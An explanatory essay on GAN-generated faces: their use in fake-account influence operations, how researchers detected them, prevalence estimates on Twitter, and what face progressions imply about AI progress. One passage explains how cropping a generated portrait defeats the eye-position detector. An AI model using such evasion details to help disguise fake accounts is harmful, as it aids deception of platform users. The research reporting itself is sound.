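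Visitors to the site needed no programming skills or graphics processor, but they could not choose the person's age or sex, or get a second picture of the same person. For a fake account, one picture is often enough. A reverse image search can trace a stolen photograph to its owner, but a newly generated face has no earlier copy online. The site became the preferred source of faces for fake accounts, according to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

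### Katie Jones

*Experts*, an Associated Press story (Satter, 2019), described a LinkedIn profile under the name Katie Jones, who claimed to be a Russia specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Her 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state and Paul Winfree, an economist under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve.

Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, became suspicious when she invited him to connect. He had recently been caught up in an unrelated spying operation, and he thought he would have heard of someone with her job. The think tank where she claimed to work said that nobody of that name worked there, and the University of Michigan could not find the degrees she listed.

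The portrait became evidence only then. The artist Mario Klingemann said it had all the hallmarks of a generated face. Hao Li, whose institute had helped make Digital Emily, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek. These expert opinions about one small picture are persuasive, but nobody traced the face to a particular generator.

The profile disappeared soon after the Associated Press contacted LinkedIn. Several experts thought it typical of espionage, but nobody established who ran it or why.

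The case is weak evidence that the face fooled anyone. Satter spoke to about 40 people who had connected with Jones, and many said they routinely accepted invitations from strangers. Winfree said he accepted every request he got, and a stolen photograph might have worked just as well on people like him. Lionel Fatton, who teaches East Asian affairs, hesitated because he did not know her, then decided there was no harm in accepting. NATO StratCom COE (2019), a research centre on strategic communications, attributed her success to the new technology behind her face, long-standing principles of deception and the nature of LinkedIn.

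### The network that Facebook removed

On 20 December 2019 Facebook removed 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that promoted a media outlet called The BL. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, linked the network to Epoch Media Group, a US media organisation, and to people in Vietnam working for it. The publisher of the group's newspaper, *The Epoch Times*, had earlier denied any link with The BL.

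Snopes (2019), a fact-checking site, first reported on The BL in October and identified hundreds of its fake accounts in November. A week before the removal, it publicly challenged Facebook to act. Facebook said its own systems had also found many of the accounts. It removed them for behaviour such as posing as Americans and posting automatically at very high frequency, not for their pictures.

The company gave DFRLab and the analysis firm Graphika early access to part of the network. Their joint report, summarised by DFRLab (2019), found dozens of accounts with generated faces, the first large-scale use its writers knew of. Other accounts used photographs copied from elsewhere online, sometimes of a person whose sex did not match the profile's name. Some accounts were opened in batches a few minutes apart.

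The analysts recognised the generated faces by mismatched earrings, distorted glasses and strange backgrounds, according to CNN's *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*. They could not tell whether the operators had used a public website or run a generator themselves.

About 55 million accounts followed the removed pages, but that count is weak evidence of the faces' influence. Most followers were outside the United States, Facebook did not say how many were real, and up to $9.5 million of advertising also supported the pages.

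### Why the eyes gave the faces away

StyleGAN was trained on aligned faces, so it puts the eyes in nearly the same place in every portrait. With the crop used for CelebA-HQ, they are about 38% and 62% of the way across the picture and 47% of the way down. This doesn't make a single picture look odd, but when analysts overlay a group of generated profile pictures, the eyes line up while the hair and backgrounds blur together. Several investigations found clusters of fake accounts this way.

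Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned this into a measurement. Software finds the centres of the two eyes, $L$ and $R$, as fractions of the picture's width and height. The program then calculates

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\lVert L - L_{\text{GAN}}\rVert + \lVert R - R_{\text{GAN}}\rVert}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

where $L_{\text{GAN}}$ and $R_{\text{GAN}}$ are the average eye positions in 10,000 generated faces. A score of 0 is a perfect match. The program gives a score of 1 to any picture in which it finds no face or more than one.

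Yang and colleagues treated scores below 0.02 as suspicious. In a profile picture 400 pixels wide, this threshold allows each eye to be about 11 pixels out of place. It flagged all 10,000 faces in the reference set and 99.4% of the faces from 1,420 fake accounts that they and a Twitter user had already identified.

Avoiding detection takes little effort. Cropping 10% from each side of a generated portrait moves the eyes to about 35% and 65% of the way across, which raises the score to 0.022, and the picture passes as normal. Tilting or stretching it can have the same effect. The rule also misses a generated portrait if the software recognises a distorted person at the edge as a second face.

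The rule also flags real photographs. It flagged 1,181 of 254,275 random Twitter profiles (0.46%). Two of the researchers inspected these by hand and agreed that at most 113 were likely to be generated, so more than nine in ten were probably real pictures whose eyes happened to be in the right place. Eye position can narrow down a search, but it cannot show on its own that a face is generated.

Graphika also found fake personas whose operators had edited a GAN face onto a photograph of a model's body and placed the result on an unrelated background. These edits move the eyes and hide the faulty collar and background. Graphika judged the method too laborious for large operations at the time.

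### A thousand LinkedIn profiles

NPR (2022) reported that Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and her colleague Josh Goldstein found more than 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with what appeared to be generated faces. Their search began after DiResta received a sales message from a profile whose portrait showed one earring, hair that vanished and reappeared, and eyes exactly in the middle of the picture.

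Many of the profiles seemed to exist to generate sales. Inverse's *AI-generated faces are taking over LinkedIn* reports that they listed more than 70 businesses as employers, though some of these may have hired marketing firms without knowing that the firms used fake profiles. The search took only a few weeks, which shows that such profiles were easy to find in large numbers, but the sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate their share of LinkedIn.

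In December 2022, Facebook's parent company Meta said that more than two thirds of the influence operations it had removed that year used GAN profile pictures, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022). This is a share of operations rather than accounts, so an operation with a single GAN face would count as much as one with hundreds. It also excludes operations that Meta never found.

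### Two estimates for Twitter

Twitter used to give researchers a live random sample of 1% of all public tweets, which let them estimate how common GAN faces were.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ricker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 254,275 | 14,989,385 |
| Dates in 2023 | 1 June | 7–15 March |
| Method | Eye position, then inspection by hand | Trained image classifier |
| Generated faces found | 54 to 113 | 7,723 |
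| Share of accounts | 0.021% to 0.044% | 0.052% |

The lower figure in Yang and colleagues' estimate counts faces that both inspectors thought highly likely to be generated, and the higher figure adds those that both thought at least likely. The range reflects uncertainty about individual pictures, and sampling error widens it to roughly 0.016% to 0.053%. Yang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the method misses altered pictures. Before sampling error is included, the estimate amounts to roughly 8,500 to 17,900 of the 40 million accounts that tweeted on one day in 2022.

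Ricker and colleagues needed a detector with a very low false-positive rate because they had about 6.5 million pictures to check after discarding those without a large enough face. Wrongly flagging 1% of the remaining pictures would have produced about 65,000 false alarms, eight times the number of generated faces they eventually reported.

Existing detectors were not good enough for this. One scored 0.95 at separating generated from real faces in the original files, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.73 after Twitter had processed the pictures. The researchers therefore uploaded 10,000 faces from This Person Does Not Exist and 10,000 FFHQ photographs to Twitter as profile pictures, downloaded them again and trained their own detector on the results. They added profile pictures of accounts with very many followers to the training data, assuming these were real. The new detector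 scored 0.9998.

To estimate the method's errors, the researchers sorted 1,000 of the most suspicious pictures by hand. They also searched for latent codes that reproduce the pictures, as Karras and colleagues had done with StyleGAN2. In a trial, one person who compared pictures with these reconstructions sorted 99 out of 100 correctly.

The detector missed about 3% of the generated faces, and 1.4% of the faces it flagged were real. After correcting for both errors, the estimate is still about 0.052%. The error rates exclude 90 of the 1,000 pictures because the researchers could not decide whether they were generated. Counting all 90 as generated would raise the estimate to about 0.054%.

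The choice of week affects the share more than these errors do. Of the 7,723 accounts, 1,996 had exactly 106 followers and belonged to one network, whose operators had set up most of them within five days in February 2023. Without those accounts the share would be 0.038%, within Yang and colleagues' range. Ricker and colleagues attribute their higher figure to better detection and to leaving out accounts with Twitter's default picture. Their comparison supports the first reason, since 440 of the faces they found were too far out of position for the eye rule to detect.

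Both studies cover only accounts that posted during the sampling period, and Ricker and colleagues trained their detector specifically on faces from Wang's site. Since Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, other researchers can no longer easily repeat the counts. Even so, the two studies used different methods and both found that GAN faces were rare, appearing on between one account in 2,000 and one in 5,000.

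### What the accounts did with the faces

The accounts found by Ricker and colleagues had a median of 60 followers, while other accounts had a median of 165. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of them, compared with 5% of a comparison group. Many posted spam about cryptocurrencies, giveaways or pornography. Of 1,000 still active in early 2024, about 36% posted about politics and 33% about finance.

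Much of this activity did not depend on anyone looking closely at the portrait. In the network of accounts with 106 followers, nearly all the pictures also appeared on other accounts, so the operators gave up the main advantage of using a unique face.

Yang and colleagues found clear faults, such as impossible collars or glasses that merged with the skin, in 60% of the pictures they examined from known fake accounts. This figure is probably too high for fake accounts in general, since visible faults help people find the accounts. Still, many operators used faulty faces, perhaps because few people notice the faults in a small profile picture. This weakens the assumption that deceivers discard faulty faces, which was the reason some laboratory tests left them out.

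Ricker and colleagues cite a study by Mink and colleagues in which participants decided whether to accept LinkedIn requests from profiles with generated faces or text. Even participants explicitly warned about fake accounts accepted 43% of these requests. An accepted request is poor evidence that a face looked real, because people also consider the job title and shared contacts, or accept everyone.

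### From GAN faces to text prompts

By 2025, DFRLab judged that pictures from diffusion models had overtaken GAN images. It based this judgment on cases and did not publish a count. A network that promoted the president of the COP28 climate summit in late 2023 mixed GAN faces with pictures of women in front of landmarks, probably made from similar text prompts. Fake Facebook accounts that attacked Moldova's pro-European government used portraits from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 that showed the upper body as well as the face and still had the generator's watermark in the corner.

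The clearest sign of a change from GANs to diffusion models comes from the Israeli marketing firm STOIC, to which Meta and OpenAI attributed a campaign aimed at Americans and Canadians. One of its operations used GAN faces, while another, probably by the same group, gave more than 100 accounts portraits from diffusion models.

An operator can use a text prompt to choose the person's age, clothes, pose and surroundings, so the eyes no longer have a fixed position. These pictures have different weaknesses. In the STOIC network, several accounts used slightly different pictures of the same man, probably because the generator Midjourney produces four pictures at a time. Other portraits had malformed hands or unnaturally perfect skin and lighting.

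The Twitter studies would have missed most such portraits, because one looked for eyes where StyleGAN places them and the other used a detector trained on StyleGAN2 faces. Either count could therefore fall later because operators had changed generators, even if they were inventing just as many people.

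## The face pictures as an argument about AI progress

Between 2014 and 2018, researchers published generated faces to show what their GANs could do. Other writers then used the faces as evidence of AI progress, and their claims ranged from a remark about fake portraits to a forecast about AI as a whole.

### Who used the faces, and for what claim

Brundage and colleagues printed their four faces in February 2018 next to a graph of progress in image recognition. The graph shows the best systems improving from about 70% correct to 98% in roughly five years, compared with 95% for people. They called image generation "even more striking" and concluded from such advances that people could use synthetic images, text and audio to impersonate others online or to sway public opinion through social media. They also argued that AI systems might soon become competent at many more tasks that matter for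 security, since the techniques were often general-purpose and had received significant attention only in the past decade. The prediction about social media came true within two years, when Facebook removed the network of fake accounts that promoted The BL.

In December 2018 James Vincent of The Verge put the faces of 2014 beside StyleGAN's, without showing any from the years between. His claim in *These faces show how far AI image generation has advanced* (2018) is only about fake images: "we're getting scarily good at it". He also named limits, quoted in Open Culture's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Realistic Photos of People, None of Whom Actually Exist* (2018): nobody could alter just any image at will with the same quality, and the work took expertise and time.

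Some outlets were less careful. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Neural Networks Are Getting Uncomfortably Accurate* said readers would probably mistake the new faces for real people. Futurism wrote that "at this rate" generated faces could become indistinguishable from reality. It also claimed that Nvidia's faces from the year before had a much lower resolution, but both systems produced 1024×1024 images. In March 2019 the blog post *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* said that Goodfellow's tweets "really bring home how fast things are improving", but it did not specify what was improving.

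The philosopher Toby Ord mentions generated faces in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In the excerpt Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he writes that neural networks "can produce photorealistic images of humans and animals", and lists this with translation, voice imitation and driving. A reader who checked the book's notes reports in the blog post *Fake 118* (2021) that the source for the faces is the Progressive GAN paper.

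Ord's argument hardly depends on the faces. He calls the ability to learn games perhaps the most important sign of things to come, because one algorithm learned both chess and Go and another learned dozens of very different Atari games. He relies on a 2016 survey for the date of human-level AI, in which researchers on average gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

The 2021 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, uses a single generated portrait as an example of progress and describes GANs as having "advanced rapidly" since 2014.

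Max Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), published by Our World in Data in December, has the longest row. It contains nine images, one for each year from 2014 to 2022, and the World Economic Forum (2022) republished it the same month. Roser writes that just three years after the first image, AI systems could make images "hard to differentiate from photographs". He then describes the growing amount of computation used in training and finds "no signs that these trends are hitting any limits anytime soon".

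The first five images come from the same papers as the faces in Goodfellow's tweet. After 2019 the row changes its method and then its subject:

| Year | System | Kind of generator | What it draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | The five systems of the face progression image | GAN | Faces, after training on faces |
| 2019 | StyleGAN2 | GAN | Faces, after training on faces |
| 2020 | Denoising diffusion, from Ho, Jain and Abbeel | Diffusion model | The subject of its training photographs |
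| 2021 | DALL-E, from OpenAI | Transformer | Whatever a text prompt describes |
| 2022 | Imagen, from Google | Diffusion model | Whatever a text prompt describes |

The 2022 picture shows a crowned Pomeranian on a king's throne, with two tiger soldiers beside it. Roser adds in a note that the newest systems often refused to generate human faces, to prevent abuse. It would therefore have been hard to continue a row of only faces, even though the systems were more capable.

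### Why faces made such a persuasive picture

Nvidia's Jaakko Lehtinen, who worked on Progressive GAN, said in Scientific American's *Spot the Fake* that the team chose faces because "it is very easy for us humans to judge the success" of the system. People are born with some ability to interpret faces and practise it all their lives.

Unlike the pictures, Progressive GAN's FID of 8.04 on FFHQ and StyleGAN's 4.40 mean nothing to someone who has never heard of FID. An essay copied on Longterm Wiki shows pictures for this reason. Its author finds benchmark scores hard to interpret intuitively and so concentrates on areas where progress is easier to see. The essay continues the row of yearly images for eight years after 2014.

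Every picture in the row is also a face, so a viewer can compare each one with its neighbour, and the yearly labels suggest how fast the pictures improved. The goal is obvious too, so anyone can tell roughly how far the 2016 face is from a photograph, whereas a graph of chess ratings doesn't show how much better a chess program could become.

*Fake 118* shows how this works on a reader. The blogger supposes that someone with a good eye or expert knowledge could tell that the portrait is not real, "but I have neither so it looks pretty good to me". Most viewers of the row react in much the same way, but his judgement is about one picture and contains no information about the method or any other task.

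### Did generated faces improve that fast?

Experts at the time were more cautious than the headlines. In October 2017, Karras and colleagues thought that convincing realism might now be within reach but that true photorealism was a long way off. A few months later, Alec Radford, the DCGAN paper's lead author, said in Scientific American that GANs could produce images that were "realistic-looking at a glance" but had a long way to go, and that high-quality video was even further away.

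The long way that Radford described took about two years for aligned portraits, and longer for GAN images in general, which were Radford's subject. Practised viewers could still recognise most of the 2018 StyleGAN's faces as fake at full size, but selected faces from StyleGAN2, released in December 2019, passed as real with untrained viewers. Futurism's "at this rate" was therefore a good forecast, at least for selected faces and untrained viewers.

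Roser dates images that were hard to tell from photographs to 2017, which is probably too early unless the images are small. Progressive GAN's faces passed as real almost half the time in Zhou and colleagues' test, but they were only 64 pixels wide. A reader looking at a grid of nine pictures on a web page sees each one at a width closer to 64 pixels than to 1024.

The impression of speed also depends on where the row starts. Roser makes this point about a different chart, which shows AI systems overtaking people on tests of handwriting, speech, images and language. The systems took more than a decade to do so on older tests and only a few years on newer ones, but he warns that this partly reflects when researchers started to compare machines with people. Had they tested language understanding earlier, progress on it would look much slower. The same applies to the row of faces, which begins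 with the first results from a new method and leaves out the patchwork faces of 2009.

Even so, GANs did improve quickly at this task. They went in five and a half years from 48-pixel grey faces to portraits that fooled many people, and none of the corrections above changes that span by more than a few years.

### Would image generation go on improving?

Days before the StyleGAN paper came out, MIT Technology Review's *Inside the world of AI that forges beautiful art and terrifying deepfakes* (2018) described GANs' need for "narrowly scoped data" as the main obstacle. To make a realistic image of a frog, a system needed hundreds of pictures of one species, preferably with the frogs facing the same way. The article still expected glitchy videos and "Picasso animals" to disappear as the algorithms improved.

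*Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2019), a list of unsolved problems by a Google Brain researcher, explained why good faces in 2018 gave no reliable estimate of when good pictures of other subjects would follow. The faces in CelebA are "extremely regular", and the best generated faces looked much more convincing than the best generated ImageNet pictures. Researchers knew this only because they had trained GANs on one dataset after another. No theory let them calculate in advance how hard a new dataset would be.

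Odena also wrote that benchmarks seemed "somewhat saturated", meaning that the best systems already scored so well that the tests could hardly measure further progress. Researchers still disagreed about how to evaluate GANs. The remark was premature for FID, since the best GAN scores on FFHQ and ImageNet kept improving for some time.

But the gains on aligned faces soon became small. In 2021, StyleGAN3's FID on them was no better than StyleGAN2's, although it stopped details from sticking to fixed pixel positions in videos. Anyone extrapolating from the faces of 2017, 2018 and 2019 would have expected much more improvement.

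Forecasts for video were also too optimistic. In 2019 Hao Li, a specialist in digital faces, predicted that deepfakes, videos with a swapped or altered face, would be "perfect in two to three years". By 2022, according to The Decoder, fake Tom Cruise videos were hard to recognise as fake, but a visual effects specialist had spent several weeks on each, and a fake video of Ukraine's president calling for surrender was easy to spot despite its low resolution. Radford's expectation that video would lag behind still images was more accurate.

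### How diffusion models replaced GANs

Image generation did keep improving, mostly through diffusion models, which hardly anyone had listed among the main approaches. In 2017 Karras and colleagues named the three most prominent approaches as GANs, variational autoencoders and autoregressive models, which generate images pixel by pixel. In 2019 Odena compared GANs with autoregressive models and flow models such as Glow. Neither list includes diffusion models.

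GANs looked like the most promising approach at the time. Odena calculated that Glow had needed 40 GPUs for two weeks to learn 256×256 faces, while Progressive GAN had needed 8 for four days to learn 1024×1024 faces. Glow therefore used about 17 times as much GPU time (560 GPU-days against 32) for images with one sixteenth of the pixels. Odena noted that the comparison is imperfect, since flow models such as Glow might also benefit from progressive growing.

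A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training of the 2020 system in Roser's row works like this:

1. Take a photograph $x_0$ and draw random noise $\epsilon$, one value for each number in the picture.
2. Mix them according to a setting $a$ between 0 and 1, where a lower $a$ means more noise.
3. Give the mixture and the noise level to a neural network, which estimates the noise.
4. Change the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared error of that estimate, then repeat with other photographs and noise levels.

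The mixture and the loss are

$$x = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x, a) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. For example, suppose that a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is −1 and $a = 0.64$. The mixed pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.9, the squared error is 0.01. Removing the estimated noise gives (−0.2 + 0.54)/0.8 = 0.425, which is close to the original 0.5.

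The 2020 system took 1,000 steps of noise removal to make a new picture, whereas a GAN needs a single pass. But its training avoids most of the problems described in earlier sections, because it has one network and one quantity to minimise. It has no discriminator that could become too strong or oscillate with the generator instead of converging.

The loss also discourages mode collapse. The network trains on every photograph in the training set, so one that could only restore dark hair would make large errors on every fair-haired person. A GAN's loss doesn't directly penalize the generator for leaving out fair hair. Odena had described the same contrast between GANs and flow models, whose training loss is infinite if they give any training photograph a probability of zero.

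Goodfellow's fellow students objected to the second network in 2014. In his interview with Bauman, he called this "a fair objection" and a large part of the reason GANs are no longer the state of the art. He said that GANs got image generation started, and that ideas without this extra complexity then superseded them.

According to The Decoder, diffusion models first matched the image quality of GANs in 2021. They overtook GANs on ImageNet, because its thousand categories have the kind of variety that GANs handled badly. At the end of that year, OpenAI presented GLIDE, a diffusion model that generates images from text. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022, and OpenAI initially prohibited generating human faces with it.

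GANs played a small part in the shift to text prompts. Bauman credits the artists Ryan Murdock and Katherine Crowson with the first openly available text-to-image systems, which combined GANs with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Goodfellow thinks GANs "didn't really participate that much" in what came afterwards, with exceptions such as GigaGAN. He adds that many image generators still use adversarial training as one component.

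Text-to-image systems then improved rapidly too, on a much wider task. The 2023 blog post *The progress of AI art* quotes a comparison of two pictures of Donald Trump and Barack Obama playing basketball, made from the same prompt a year apart. The first is "a nightmarish blob" of flesh and the second "practically photo-real". This is again a single chosen example, but it is harder than a portrait because it needs two recognisable people, their whole bodies and an action.

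The people who expected image generation to keep improving were right, and MIT Technology Review's Picasso animals mostly disappeared. But the trend in GAN faces was a poor basis for that prediction, because it flattened at about the time diffusion models took over, and the next big gains were in what a system could draw rather than in how realistic a portrait looked. The limits Vincent listed in 2018 became outdated sooner than the faces did. By the end of 2022, a person could type a sentence and get a realistic picture of nearly any scene within seconds.

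In 2026, generating realistic still portraits of strangers is close to a solved problem, though viewers can still spot the fakes in some tests. Goodfellow told Bauman in November 2025 that AI fakes "can be good enough that it's really hard to tell". In Kramer and colleagues' tests, even generated pictures of celebrities passed as real to viewers familiar with the celebrities.

### Does AI in general improve at this rate?

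None of the writers above claimed that all of AI was improving as fast as the faces in the row, but some came close. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018), a profile of Goodfellow, suggested that historians would probably see GANs as "a big step toward creating machines with a human-like consciousness". Goodfellow's own forecast in the profile was more modest: he expected the next big wave of GANs in science and engineering, in the search for better medicines and batteries. A year later Odena found that most of the successes were still in images, "clearly the easiest domain for GANs". AI did spread into science, but Roser's history of AI does not credit GANs.

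The row of face pictures can't show a rate of progress, because a rate is an amount per year and the pictures give no amount. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses the rate of progress in chess, where progress can be measured in Elo ratings. Chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for decades, although computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially. The writer took this as a sign that exponential inputs can produce slower gains in performance. Some readers replied that a steady rise in Elo is itself exponential.

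Both sides can point to the same numbers. Under the Elo formula, a program that is $d$ points stronger than its opponent has expected odds of

$$10^{d/400}$$

to 1, if draws count as half a win. A program that gains 40 points a year improves in a straight line by rating. Measured by its odds against the version of the first year, it improves by 26% a year and reaches 10 to 1 after ten years.

The choice of measure matters even more for faces. The number of values in an image grew 64-fold from 2016 to 2017 but did not grow from 2017 to 2018, while FID on FFHQ fell by 45%. Without an agreed unit for faces, let alone one that also covers translation and driving, the claim "AI improves at this rate" has no definite meaning.

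**Writers choose the examples that moved.** Brundage and colleagues warned of this on the page before their faces. Much of robotics, they wrote, had not changed nearly so dramatically, and researchers often study a task in the first place because it is "particularly tractable". They also listed signs that a task is likely to suit AI:

- a perfect mathematical model or simulation of the task exists
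- short-term signals of progress are available
- there is abundant data on people doing it successfully
- it does not require a broader understanding of the world, or common sense

Aligned portraits fit most of this list. Photographs are plentiful, anyone can see whether new faces look better than earlier ones, and a generator can produce a head and shoulders without modeling what the person is doing.

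Selection could make AI progress look much faster than it is. Suppose that 20 areas of AI will each reach human level at a random time, uniformly distributed over the next 40 years. An area takes 20 years on average, but the fastest of the 20 takes an average of 40/21, or about 1.9 years. A picture from the fastest area would be accurate and still make AI look about ten times faster than it is. The essay on Longterm Wiki acknowledges that it picked areas where progress is easy to visualise, which is a milder kind of selection and reasonable for an introduction.

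Training rewards a GAN only for matching its training photographs, so the best possible result is a face that nobody can tell from a photograph. The first panels therefore make progress look dramatic, and later ones would make it look as if it had stopped. A row of aligned faces from 2020 to 2026 would show almost no change, even though image generators learned to draw nearly anything in those years. This objection counts against sceptics as well as optimists, because an unchanging row would not be evidence that AI had stalled.

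Defenders of the picture have good answers to some of this. Brundage and colleagues called the advances early indicators, and an indicator can be useful without measuring a rate. The general-purpose techniques on which they based their case did spread. Goodfellow finds it "a little bit surprising" that almost everything powerful built in the past several years contains a generative model, a system that learns to produce new examples of its training data. When his textbook on deep learning came out in 2016, he and his co-authors thought they were biasing it towards what they knew. On this view, the faces were an early sign of something general, although the GAN itself did not last.

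Progress in other areas was uneven. An essay in the magazine Works in Progress noted that fully self-driving cars had not arrived after more than a decade of promises that they were only a few years away. Its writer still thought that progress across the board had been faster than many people would have predicted. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, years later than companies had promised. Progress in language was faster. In December 2022 Roser wrote that AI systems could not yet produce long, coherent texts, and left open whether progress would slow down. Language models can now write such texts.

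Someone who concluded from the faces in 2019 that AI was about to improve quickly would have been broadly right, but the faces were weak evidence, because they would have looked the same if only image generation had improved. Roser's chart of training computation was better evidence because it covers many kinds of system on one scale. It shows the computation used for training doubling about every six months since around 2010. But it measures what goes into AI systems, not what they can do, so it has the problem that CITP described for chess.
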